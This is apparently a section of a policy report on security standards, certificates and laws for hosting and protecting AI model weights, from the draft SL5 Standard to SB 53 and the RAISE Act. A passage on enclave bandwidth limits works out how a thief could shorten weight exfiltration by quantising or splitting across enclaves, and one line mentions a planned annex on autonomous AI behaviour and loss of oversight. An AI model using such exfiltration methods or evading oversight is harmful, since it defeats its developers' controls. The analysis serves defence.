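*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) sets out requirements for SL5, the highest security level. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of engineers and security specialists, published version 0.1 in March 2026. Contributors included Anthropic's Jason Clinton and the chief information security officers of OpenAI and Fluidstack, who do not necessarily endorse all of it. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

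The attacker in the draft's threat model is comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. They can also use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. The draft is broader than RAND's levels because it also covers sabotage and the theft of research.

The standard has 43 controls in 10 families. It is an overlay, meaning that it adds to an existing catalogue, NIST SP 800-53. It repeats NIST's wording for each control, then fills in blanks or adds guidance, so an assessor who knows SP 800-53 can see what is new. For example, NIST requires devices to prove their identity before they connect and lets each organisation specify which devices. The overlay specifies the AI chips that handle the most sensitive models, and its guidance requires those chips to identify one another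 without relying on the servers that house them.

Several controls address the foundation's gaps. AI chips must encrypt what they send to one another, reject firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, and support remote attestation, in which a chip provides a signed statement about the software it is running. Racks that process protected models need shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. None of the 43 controls deals specifically with management controllers.

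Meeting all 43 requirements would not be enough to reach SL5, because this version covers only what companies must plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips. They would also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. A provider could not meet every requirement with today's commercial chips. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on the server's main processor to isolate their memory, whereas the standard requires the GPU to control that isolation itself. The draft also requires companies to screen all outside data for attacks aimed at AI systems, but it acknowledges that the best available screening does not stop sophisticated attackers. An auditor could confirm that the screening ran, but not that it would catch such an attack.

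### Weight enclaves and the bandwidth limit

Under the standard, developers work on a network with no outside connections. It contains **weight enclaves**, smaller isolated networks that hold the protected models and every system that needs direct access to their weights. Only code that the company has tested and signed can run in the enclaves, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Researchers use the rest of the network, where they can send requests to a model but cannot read its weights.

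The last line of defence is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. It works because the weights of a large model take up far more space than its answers. If the weights occupy *W* bytes and the outlet passes *B* bits per second, copying them takes

T = 8*W*/*B* seconds

A 2-terabyte file contains 16 trillion bits, so sending it through a 1-megabit-per-second outlet at full capacity takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. A thief who used only a tenth of the capacity to avoid notice would need about five years. Over an ordinary 400-gigabit-per-second link inside a cluster, the same file takes 40 seconds.

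At about four bytes of text per token, a 1-megabit-per-second outlet can carry roughly 31,000 tokens a second, enough for about 300 simultaneous answers at 100 tokens a second each. That may be enough for a research team but is far too little for a popular public service. If a service needed a 10-gigabit-per-second outlet, a thief who could use all of it could copy the weights in 27 minutes. RAND points out that developers usually need their models to be available online, which limits how far they can isolate them. The SL5 network is for development, training and internal use, so an ordinary inference company could not adopt this design for its public service.

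A thief could also shorten the 185 days. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 would shrink the file to a quarter of its size and cut the time to 46 days, though the model would lose some accuracy. If five enclaves held the same model, each with its own outlet, the thief could take a different part through each. Using both methods, the thief could copy the model in about nine days. The thief might also want something smaller than the weights, such as a 10-megabyte file of training code, which would pass through the same outlet in 80 seconds.

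Thiergart and colleagues don't specify the speed limit, which they say should depend on the model's size and the expected attacker. They also state that companies need other safeguards if the outputs they must send out are not much smaller than the model. An auditor can test a speed limit more directly than most controls, by sending data through the outlet and timing it. But the auditor also has to establish that data can't leave any other way, including on disks that staff carry out.

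The standard itself relies on such disks. Each enclave has to sit in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly, so large transfers between them have to travel on encrypted physical media. This conflicts with how some companies train models. Microsoft, for example, links distant data centres by dedicated fibre to train one model across them. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training might work with a daily exchange by disk, and they list the problem as one of the draft's main open questions.

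### Who certifies the building?

The standard's physical security requirements draw on the rules for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material. These rooms have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against radio signals, and alarms that guards must answer within minutes. The standard also requires entry through interlocking doors and at least two authorised people present whenever anyone is inside.

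A government body accredits the intelligence version. In the SL5 version, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager grants accreditation, and company vetting replaces government security clearances. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

The doubt is well founded because this is what ISO/IEC calls a first-party check, so a customer would have to trust the company's word about a room that almost no outsider may enter. The officer who signs may also report to executives who want the site open on time. An outside auditor would remove that conflict of interest, but the auditor's staff would need access to some of the most sensitive rooms in the industry, and the company would have to vet them too. Thiergart and colleagues consider private vetting inherently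 limited and suggest that companies may need the government's help with it.

### The NIST overlays and the ETSI standard

NIST is preparing AI overlays for SP 800-53. It renamed them from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October 2026 because an executive order had told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned overlays: adapting and using generative models, using and fine-tuning predictive models, running a single agent, running several agents, and developing AI systems. The overlay for developers is the most relevant to protecting weights. None of the five is specifically for companies that rent out GPUs.

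The project is at an early stage. By its October update, NIST had released a concept paper (August 2025) and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive models (January 2026). The outline (NIST, 2026) assumes that an organisation already has the catalogue's moderate-impact controls, though NIST invited other suggestions. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from the stricter high-impact set for training centres. An overlay based on the moderate set would have to add the missing high-impact controls to offer similar protection.

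Europe already has a finished standard, but it is much less specific. On 8 December 2025, the European standards body ETSI adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) as EN 304 223, replacing a technical specification from that April. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw conflicting standards. The standard's 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal, and each contains provisions that are either mandatory ("shall") or recommended ("should").

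It requires developers to put "proportionate protections" in place for confidential weights. One developer might meet that requirement with encryption and a short list of authorised staff, while another might build an enclave. It recommends independent security testers but does not require them.

The standard affects hosts mostly through their customers. An inference company probably counts as a "system operator", which includes businesses that deploy AI systems for others under contract, so it would have duties of its own. A company that only rents out servers probably doesn't count, but ETSI recommends that developers and operators who use a cloud make sure their contracts support compliance. A GPU cloud that has signed no such contract could ignore the standard.

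ETSI also planned a companion document, TS 104 216, on how to assess a system against the standard. It was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Without shared guidance, two assessors could disagree about whether the same safeguards are proportionate for the same model weights.

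## Which certificates and ratings cover AI hosting today?

Providers can already choose among several certificates with AI in their names. ISO/IEC 42001 certifies how a company manages AI, STAR for AI covers a particular AI service, and HITRUST certifies an AI system that is already running. All three can cover hosting, though they were designed for a much wider range of companies than those that rent out GPUs. Rating firms also grade hosts, sometimes without asking them first.

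### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is the AI counterpart of ISO/IEC 27001. According to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, the certifier assesses the company's management system. The auditor checks how the company handles the risks of its AI. Accreditation, the three-year term and the yearly visits work as they do for ISO/IEC 27001.

Suppose two GPU cloud providers both list "a customer may read data left in GPU memory" as a risk. One wipes the memory between rentals and tests the wipe, while the other decides the risk is small and has a manager sign a form accepting it. Both could be certified if they followed their own procedures, so a customer can't tell from the certificate how secure a provider is.

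### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, publishes a list of safeguards called the AI Controls Matrix. The matrix is now at version 1.1 and has 18 domains, 247 controls and 320 questions, according to Linford & Co's *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001*. The alliance writes separate audit guidance for cloud providers, model providers, application providers, and the "orchestration" providers that connect models to tools and data. The guidance for hosts is *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026).

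Several controls address gaps in the older standards. One requires the provider to check for tampering by comparing the cryptographic hashes of checkpoints, which are short fingerprints that change if the file changes. The provider must do this at least once a year or whenever the model changes hands, and more often where the risk is higher. A yearly comparison would give little protection to a training run that saves checkpoints every few hours, because the run could resume from an altered file long before the next check. Another control is more useful here because it requires each model to be signed and the signature to be checked every time the model loads from storage.

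The guidance also covers physical access, the subject of Habryka's dispute with Anthropic. An auditor should confirm that entry logs would reveal tampering, that contracts give customers audit rights over physical access, and that the provider regularly shares the logs with customers. Under a separate control, customers take part in granting high-risk administrator roles "where applicable". A host that met these requirements would give a developer considerably more evidence of its security than its own assurances would.

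Some of the audit guidance looks like an editing mistake. The control on output monitoring requires the provider to log what its models produce, but its audit steps check whether the clocks on different machines agree. The control that limits which tools AI agents can use has audit steps about users' consent and identity records. An auditor who followed the steps literally could pass a host that logged no outputs, although the alliance tells auditors to use professional judgement and a competent auditor would notice the mismatch.

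### Tenant isolation, from the wording to the test

A host with more than one customer has to keep each customer out of the others' data. Control I&S-06 in the matrix requires that customers' access be "appropriately segmented and segregated, monitored and restricted". The word "appropriately" lets the provider choose the method.

The Cloud Security Alliance gives the auditor seven steps for checking that customers are isolated from one another. The auditor checks that the provider has written policies on isolation, has put network and logical barriers in place, and restricts each customer to its own resources. The auditor also reviews evidence of regular tests of the barriers, reads the provider's plan for responding to a breach between customers, checks that monitoring could detect one, and asks about staff training. Four more steps, from the alliance's older cloud catalogue, mostly involve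 reviewing evidence. An auditor could also rent two accounts to see whether one can reach the other, but none of the steps requires it.

Many clusters link their servers with InfiniBand, a fast network on which partitions separate the customers. In one cluster that Nanos and colleagues tested, the provider had created a new partition but left the default one active, so the testers could see 532 hostnames and endpoints, some of them belonging to other customers. An auditor who asked only for proof of a separate partition would have received it and missed the failure, which logging in as a customer and listing the visible machines would have revealed.

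More specific criteria don't necessarily help, because a provider could meet them by using a named product and still be insecure. SemiAnalysis' criteria for GPU clouds include "vCluster or similar isolation beyond container-based only", according to vCluster, which sells the software and so has an interest in the point. Containers on one machine share its operating system, so a flaw there can expose all of them. One of the worst failures Nanos and colleagues found was at a provider that used vCluster. The provider had set it up with shared servers, against the maker's advice, and much of its other software was more than two years old. The testers used these flaws to run commands in a second customer account, which they also owned.

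### STAR for AI

The alliance uses the matrix in STAR for AI, a programme with a public registry. For Level 1, a provider answers a questionnaire on how its AI service implements the controls, and the alliance lists the service without involving an auditor. The provider can also submit its answers to an automated scorer, which awards a badge if they pass. The scorer relies on a large language model, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Valid-AI-ted Overview* (2025). It may catch vague or missing answers, but it cannot inspect the provider's machines, so a false answer could score as well as a true one.

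Level 2 requires an outside auditor. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* page lists four routes: ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, both together, or SOC 2. Every route also includes the scored questionnaire. For the ISO routes, the alliance's *Submission Guide* (2026) requires the certification auditor to make the submission, which makes it harder for a provider to pass off an altered certificate.

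A Level 2 listing from the programme's first months may mean less than a recent one. At the launch in November 2025, a company needed an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed questionnaire and an automated score, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*. None of these required an auditor to test the matrix's controls. The Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* now describes Level 2 as an independent assessment that uses the matrix to extend the ISO audit. A buyer should check when and how a company obtained its listing, and ask the auditor which of the matrix's controls it tested.

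Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) reports that the Cloud Security Alliance is planning an annex on catastrophic risk, including autonomous behaviour by AI systems, loss of human oversight and failures across whole clouds. The alliance expects to publish it in December 2027.

### HITRUST

HITRUST, which began in US health care, writes its own requirements, approves the outside assessors who test against them, and issues the certificates after checking the assessors' work. Its AI certificate is available only for deployed systems and covers the model, the platform beneath it, any specialised computing hardware, and the ordinary IT around them.

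The HITRUST specification contains up to 44 AI requirements, depending on the system, and addresses 13 threats, including model theft, poisoning and prompt injection. A host would have to encrypt AI assets at rest, restrict access to models and watch for suspicious changes to them. HITRUST designed these requirements to be added to one of its general assessments. The AI certificate is valid for one year with either of the two smaller assessments, e1 and i1, and for two years with the largest, r2.

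HITRUST now also sells the AI certificate on its own, according to its *AI Trust Requires More Than AI Ambition*. No heading in the AI requirements covers keeping a host's customers apart, so a buyer concerned about that should ask whether the host also holds a general certificate. HITRUST's *Robust AI System Security Assurance* promotes the AI certificate as proof that systems are secure in practice, whereas it says ISO/IEC 42001 shows intent. HITRUST's assessors do test more specific safeguards, but no audit that works from requirements and evidence can prove that a system is secure.

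It is doubtful whether a company that only rents out bare GPU servers could get the AI certificate. HITRUST accepts "AI platform providers", whose services let others deliver AI products, but it also says the certificate is for organisations that deploy AI. Such a company could still seek an r2 certificate for its data centres. HITRUST's r2 letter for an IBM hosting service that is not specific to AI names individual data centres and the landlords who run them, so a customer can check whether the right building is listed. The certificate stays valid for two years provided that, among other conditions, IBM makes yearly progress on its corrective plans and has no breach that it must report to the authorities. If IBM fails a condition, HITRUST investigates and may revoke the certificate.

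### Who holds what

SOC 2 has no central public register, and providers usually announce their certificates on their own websites. The STAR registry is easier to search. By May 2026, Anthropic, Microsoft, Sierra and Zendesk had submitted entries to it, and Microsoft and Zendesk had reached Level 2. Microsoft's certificate covers Microsoft 365, its office software, but not the GPUs that Azure rents out. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Anthropic, Sierra and Zendesk had posted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates by autumn 2025.

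| Company | What it holds or displays | What that covers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds | HITRUST certificates | Cloud services; HITRUST states that the largest clouds have included their AI computing |
| IBM | HITRUST r2 | One hosting service at listed data centres |
| Anthropic | ISO/IEC 42001 | How the company manages AI |
| Microsoft 365 | STAR for AI Level 2 | Office software |
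| Zendesk | STAR for AI Level 2 | Customer-service software |
| Fluidstack | ISO 27001 and SOC 2 badges | Set out in reports that customers must request |
| Vast.ai | SOC 2, by its own account | The marketplace, though other firms run the machines |

The early STAR for AI entries came from companies that sell AI software. Companies that rent out GPUs still usually provide a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate as evidence of their security.

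### Outside-in ratings

Firms such as Bitsight and SecurityScorecard rate companies' security over the internet, without logging in to their systems. Bitsight gives a number between 250 and 900, and SecurityScorecard gives a letter from A to F. The rater works out which internet addresses and domain names belong to the company, then looks for signs of weak security: outdated software, services that should not be open to the public, badly configured encryption or email, leaked staff passwords, and traffic from infected machines. It repeats the scans continually, so a score can change without an audit or an expiry date.

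The rater then combines the findings. In the simplest version, category *i* gets a score *sᵢ* out of 100 and a weight *wᵢ*, with the weights adding up to 1, and the total is

S = Σ *wᵢsᵢ*

Any security rating that averages scores can hide a single critical flaw. If a GPU cloud scores 90 for encryption (weight 0.3), 80 for exposed services (0.4) and 100 for leaked passwords (0.3), its total is 89. Suppose one of its 5,000 public addresses then exposes a service that gives full control of a server. If the rater lowers the exposure score in proportion to the share of addresses affected, the total drops by 0.008 points. Commercial raters give severe findings more weight, so a real score would drop further.

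Hosting companies are also difficult to rate because their customers use their IP addresses. A rater has to decide whether an infected machine reflects on the host or on the tenant who rented it. If the rater wrongly blames the host, a careful company can score badly because of its customers' mistakes.

An external scan could have detected some of the problems Nanos and colleagues found. At the provider with the outdated vCluster setup, for example, the program that controls workloads on each server was reachable at a public address. A scan could not have detected the default partition on the InfiniBand network or the monitoring key that gave access to every customer's logs, and it cannot show who is able to read a weight file. Outside-in ratings are useful for screening a long list of suppliers, but a good score is weak evidence of security inside a cluster.

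### ClusterMAX

SemiAnalysis' ClusterMAX ratings come from testers who rent or borrow the providers' machines. For the latest edition, *ClusterMAX 3.0*, published in September 2026, Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) reviewed 77 of the 323 providers they track and gave medals to only 19. CoreWeave and Nebius are in the Platinum tier, Oracle and Google Cloud in Gold, and Azure in Silver. Another 15 providers received a "participation ribbon" for doing the bare minimum. Fluidstack moved to "Unavailable", a tier for services the testers can't try themselves, so its placement does not reflect a judgment about its security.

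The ratings cover managed clusters, which come with software for running jobs already installed. They don't cover the landlord's building or an inference company's API. Only about a third of the providers reviewed got extensive testing, and the rest got a lighter review. A full test includes a security audit that takes minutes, performance tests that take hours and reliability tests that take days.

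SemiAnalysis' *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works* lists security as one of ten criteria, alongside others such as storage, pricing and availability. It gives no numerical weights. If all ten counted equally, a provider with 95 points on nine criteria and 40 on security would still average 89.5. The raters may be stricter than that, since vCluster reports that they treat a lack of tenant isolation as a critical failure. But commercial strength clearly counts too. Nanos and colleagues cite Nebius' ability to charge premium prices and its business decisions when explaining why it rose to Platinum.

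SemiAnalysis also grades providers against one another, so a medal shows that a provider compares well with its competitors, which may be weak. When Azure still held a Gold rating, the testers found an NVIDIA driver there older than the minimum safe version. In another comparison, a Bronze provider failed all four version checks.

The raters depend on the machines a provider gives them, which may be better or worse than what customers get. One provider blamed a missing security key on the rush to hand over a cluster that wasn't yet ready for production. *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) states that no client's payments affected the ratings. The raters also resisted pressure from at least one provider, whose marketing team asked them twice to remove or soften a sentence about other customers' machines being visible. They kept the finding and corrected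 the month in which they had run the test.

### The Appia Foundation

With so many schemes, a provider may have to answer similar questions for several auditors, and its customers then have to compare the answers. The Appia Foundation aims to write common specifications for such assessments. The Linux Foundation (2026), which supports open-source projects, launched it in June with 13 members. Three develop AI models (OpenAI, Google and Microsoft), and three sell AI insurance, testing or compliance services (Armilla AI, Nemko and Naaia). The others are Mastercard, the chip designer Arm, and the industrial and telecoms companies Siemens, Schneider Electric, Omron, Mitsubishi Electric and Ericsson. Google and Microsoft run large clouds, but no specialist GPU cloud is among the members.

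Appia does not certify anyone. It plans two layers of specifications, one setting out the requirements for an AI system and the other how to assess it. At launch it offered a white paper, and the specifications were still to come. Philip Dawson of Armilla, an AI insurer, places Appia between the standards and the assessments that check them. His case for shared criteria in *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems* (Dawson, 2026) is partly commercial, and Armilla would benefit directly: insurers can price a risk more confidently if they can compare the evidence.

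The part most relevant to hosting is what Appia calls evidence pass-through. A cloud would show once that it meets the relevant specification, and the inference companies on its servers would reuse that evidence in their own assessments. HITRUST already does something similar, and estimates that health companies may be able to inherit up to 85% of their requirements from a certified cloud. Reusing evidence could help customers understand security across a chain of suppliers, which is hard to do from separate audits. But if an assessor wrongly approves a cloud's tenant isolation, every company that reuses the result repeats the mistake.

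### Resistance to theft by states

None of these schemes certifies that a host could stop a well-resourced state from stealing model weights. Most don't specify an attacker. HITRUST says it aims to reduce risk to an acceptable level and leave the rest to cyber insurance. AIUC-1, a standard linked to insurance, mainly covers AI agents. The SL5 Standard defines a state attacker, but it is an early draft with no outside certifier.

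| Scheme | What it certifies or rates | Who checks | Certifies resistance to state-level theft of weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | A provider's controls over a period | Licensed accountant | No; the report ranks no attackers |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | A security management system | Certifier | No; the company decides which risks to accept |
| FedRAMP | A cloud service for US agencies | FedRAMP and a recognised assessor | No; its classes are not levels of attacker |
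| ISO/IEC 42001 | An AI management system | Certifier | No; it sets no level of security |
| STAR for AI Level 1 | An AI service | The provider itself, with optional automated scoring | No |
| STAR for AI Level 2 | An AI service | Certifier or accountant, depending on the route | No, though the matrix includes controls on model integrity |
| HITRUST AI certificate | A deployed AI system | Approved assessor, then HITRUST | No, though model theft is one of its 13 threats |
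| Outside-in rating | A company's visible internet systems | Rating firm | No; it can't see how the provider protects weights |
| ClusterMAX | A managed GPU cluster | SemiAnalysis | No; security is one of ten criteria |
| Appia specifications | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | No |
| SL5 Standard, version 0.1 | Nothing yet; it sets requirements for a developer's systems and sites | The company accredits its own sites | No, though its authors wrote it for this purpose |

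## Who requires providers to be certified?

None of the main AI laws in the United States or the European Union requires a company that hosts models to hold a security certificate. Most providers get certified because customers ask for it or because they want to sell to governments. The laws place security duties on the developers of the most advanced models, who have to get what they need from their hosts by contract. A few developers have also promised outside security audits in their safety policies.

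### Customers' contracts

A contract binds the host directly and can require things that no standard audit covers, such as a list of everyone with access to a building. The terms a customer can get depend on its bargaining power. A developer that pays $1.25 billion a month for a data centre can negotiate inspection rights, but a start-up that rents eight GPUs for a week will probably have to accept the provider's standard terms and whatever SOC 2 report the provider has.

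Outsiders rarely see the large contracts, as Anthropic's exchange with Habryka showed, so they can't tell whether the biggest customers require more than the usual certificates. A contract also gives rights only to the companies that sign it, so an inference company's customers have no contractual right to demand anything from the cloud provider that rents it GPUs.

### Government purchasing

To sell cloud services to US federal agencies, a provider generally needs a FedRAMP certification. This requirement applies to the host itself, but only for the services it sells to agencies.

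Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audits of AI developers in their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements for health and defence. The audits would cover information security as well as model behaviour.

The European Commission proposed rules for public purchasing of cloud services on 3 June 2026, as part of a Cloud and AI Development Act. The act was still going through the legislature on 18 November, according to *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS). It would set four assurance levels for cloud services that public bodies use. It mainly addresses Europe's dependence on foreign providers, but Irion and Warso, in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), expect it to leave that dependence largely unchanged.

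### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act uses "provider" to mean the company that develops a model, not the cloud company that runs it. Developers of the most advanced models can show that they comply with the act by signing a voluntary code. The code's security rules are in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025).

A developer that signs the code must first set a "Security Goal", which names the attackers its safeguards should stop. It must include insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. Developers must add any other attackers they expect, so a developer that does not expect attacks from a foreign intelligence agency could leave it out. The code is still more demanding than SOC 2 on this point.

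The code then lists objectives and pairs each with a measure. For weights that the developer has not released to the public, the measures include:

- a register of every device and location that stores a copy
- encryption in storage and in transit, with the keys in a dedicated security chip
- processing inside isolated hardware that supports remote attestation, "as appropriate"
- a check at least every six months of who and what may access the weights
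- restricted entry to data centres, with regular inspections for unauthorised people and devices

A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, if it explains the choice in a report to the EU's AI Office. The security commitment does not apply to models less capable than one that anybody can already download.

The code calls for outside security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and it initially leaves that judgement to the developer. It is stricter about testing a model's behaviour, which must involve independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. The AI Office may therefore receive an outsider's findings on whether a model could help build a weapon, but only the developer's own account of how well it protects the model's weights.

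None of these duties falls on a host. But a developer that rents machines from a host needs the host's help to keep the register or restrict entry to the building, so it would have to write those requirements into the rental contract.

### California and New York

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces California's law on advanced AI. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliated companies. They must each publish a framework describing, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against theft and tampering, and how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. The law does not prescribe any particular safeguard or require an audit, and a developer could apparently meet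 the third-party provision by stating that it uses no outside assessors.

The developer must follow the framework it publishes, but it may redact passages to protect its cybersecurity. It must describe and justify what it removes. The security section is an obvious candidate for redaction, so the public may learn least about security.

The reporting rule is also narrow. A theft of model weights counts on its own as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer might not have to report a theft that hurt nobody.

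An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but its backers dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a state Assembly committee analysis. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that did not become law, also included third-party auditing, according to another Assembly analysis.

When the governor first signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, it called for "reasonable" technical and physical protections against unauthorised access to a model, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The governor signed an amendment replacing that text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, requires large developers to describe "in detail"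 how they handle the same topics as in California. The final version also leaves out a third-party audit that appeared in earlier drafts, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Some hosts also develop models, but that does little for their customers. Google, for example, would have to publish a framework for its own frontier models. The framework would not have to cover Claude's weights on Google's cloud, because Claude is another developer's model.

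### Europe's cloud certificate

NIS2, a general EU cybersecurity directive, covers companies that host AI models. Cloud and data-centre companies answer to the authorities of the member state where they have their main establishment (Clifford Chance, *EU cyber reforms proposed, including overhauled Cybersecurity Act*, 2026). This supervision does not give customers certificates they can use to compare providers.

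The EU has for years planned a European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS), which would give cloud services a single certificate valid across the EU. In February 2026 a final draft was still pending, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026). EUISS, the EU's foreign-policy research institute, attributes the delay to disagreement among member states over whether a security certificate should also cover digital sovereignty. Digital Watch's *EU revises Cybersecurity Act to streamline certification* attributes it to procedural complexity and notes that the EU has formally adopted only one certification scheme since 2019, for a different purpose.

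In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act that would confine certificates to technical risks. It expects work on EUCS, the EU's planned certification scheme for cloud services, to resume, and the Cloud and AI Development Act to deal with sovereignty separately. Even a finished EUCS would be voluntary unless another EU or national law made it compulsory.

### Bills in Congress

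Three federal proposals would add some outside inspection, but none had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced on 23 July, includes independent audits, with duties that vary by the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor.

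Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals as they stood on 4 December. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so an auditor might have only the developer's own promises to check against. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It appears to be the bill that Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office outlined on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

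An on-site evaluator could examine how a developer protects its weights as well as how its models behave. Many of the weights are in rented data centres, so it would matter a great deal whether the evaluator could enter those too.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who has the duty | Outside check of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Developers of the most advanced models | Only if the developer lacks the expertise |
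| SB 53 | Law | Large developers | None required |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Large developers | None required |
| NIS2 | Law | Hosts, among many other companies | Supervision by national authorities |
| EUCS | Not adopted | Cloud providers that choose to apply | The certificate itself |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Developers, by size | Independent audits, in the July version |

### Developers' own promises

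Most large developers publish a safety policy for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these policies against 65 criteria, including whether third parties would verify that a developer's security measures are good enough. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantial process for this, and each scored 25% on that criterion. Anthropic mentioned planned independent audits but did not make them mandatory. OpenAI required "independent security audits" for models in its High capability category but gave no detail for Critical, the category above it.

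Developers were more willing to describe their security than to let others check it. Amazon scored 74% for its security measures overall, the highest of the 12 developers, after writing nearly three pages of specifics, such as the names of encryption standards. xAI scored zero because it wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

The scores measure companies' written policies, and a company may do more or less than its policy promises. They also date from December 2025, and developers revise these policies. Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification. Under SB 53, large developers must now publish any material change to their framework within 30 days and give a reason for it, so customers can at least see when a developer drops a commitment to be audited.

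SB 53 also makes such promises riskier, because a developer that includes an outside audit in its framework could break the law by skipping the audit. A competitor that never promised one faces no such risk, so a cautious lawyer might advise the developer to promise less.

### Should certification be compulsory?

The main argument for a mandate is that customers pay to prevent their own losses and not other people's. Suppose a safeguard costs *c* a year and lowers the yearly chance of a theft by *d*. If a theft would cost the developer *L* and everyone else *H*, the developer gains from buying the safeguard when

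*c* < *dL*

but society as a whole gains when

*c* < *d*(*L* + *H*)

Suppose a safeguard costs $3 million and lowers the chance of theft by one percentage point. It is worth $2 million to a developer that would lose $200 million in a theft, so the developer declines it. If the thief would also cause $1 billion of damage to others, the safeguard is worth $12 million in total. Customers' contracts will not make up the difference, because the people who would suffer the damage are not customers.

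ARI, a US advocacy group that favours stronger regulation, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that companies should owe the public reasonable cybersecurity, so that the public has recourse when they fail. It also wants agencies to have the power to set and update standards. ARI preferred the RAISE Act as a model, but New York amended that act a few months later to resemble SB 53. Brundage and colleagues also think publishing more information is not enough, because many security details have to stay confidential and only an expert with access can judge them.

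Opponents of mandates worry that a law would freeze today's standards. Europe's experience with EUCS supports this concern, since a law that depended on that certificate would have been held up for years. Voluntary standards can also be slow to change, and the current SOC 2 criteria date from 2017. To avoid this problem, the EU code lets developers substitute better measures, and the experts who led the drafting recommend a review about every two years, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

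Cost is a more serious objection for small hosts. An audit programme that costs $250,000 a year is 5% of revenue for a host that earns $5 million, but 0.005% for one that earns $5 billion. Lawmakers usually respond by exempting small companies. California raised its revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million while the legislature was considering SB 53. For hosts, revenue is a poor guide to risk, because a small GPU cloud can store a very valuable model. A rule based on what a host stores would work better. For example, a law could allow developers to put their most capable models' weights only on machines that have passed a specified inspection. The many hosts that never handle such weights would be unaffected.

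A mandate could also encourage box-ticking, a danger that Brundage and colleagues acknowledge even though they favour audits. If a law required only "a SOC 2 report", a host could comply with one that covered just its billing portal. Lawmakers could specify the scope, but they would also need a test worth requiring. A mandate passed today would mostly require hosts to buy the SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates that many already have.

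## Which evidence can an outsider check directly?

Anyone can scan the servers that a provider exposes to the internet, which is how outside-in security ratings work. Customers mostly depend on the provider's word for what happens inside the data centre. Even FedRAMP 20x's machine-readable evidence comes from scripts that the provider writes and runs. Confidential computing, a feature of recent processors and GPUs, lets a customer check directly which software a remote server has loaded.

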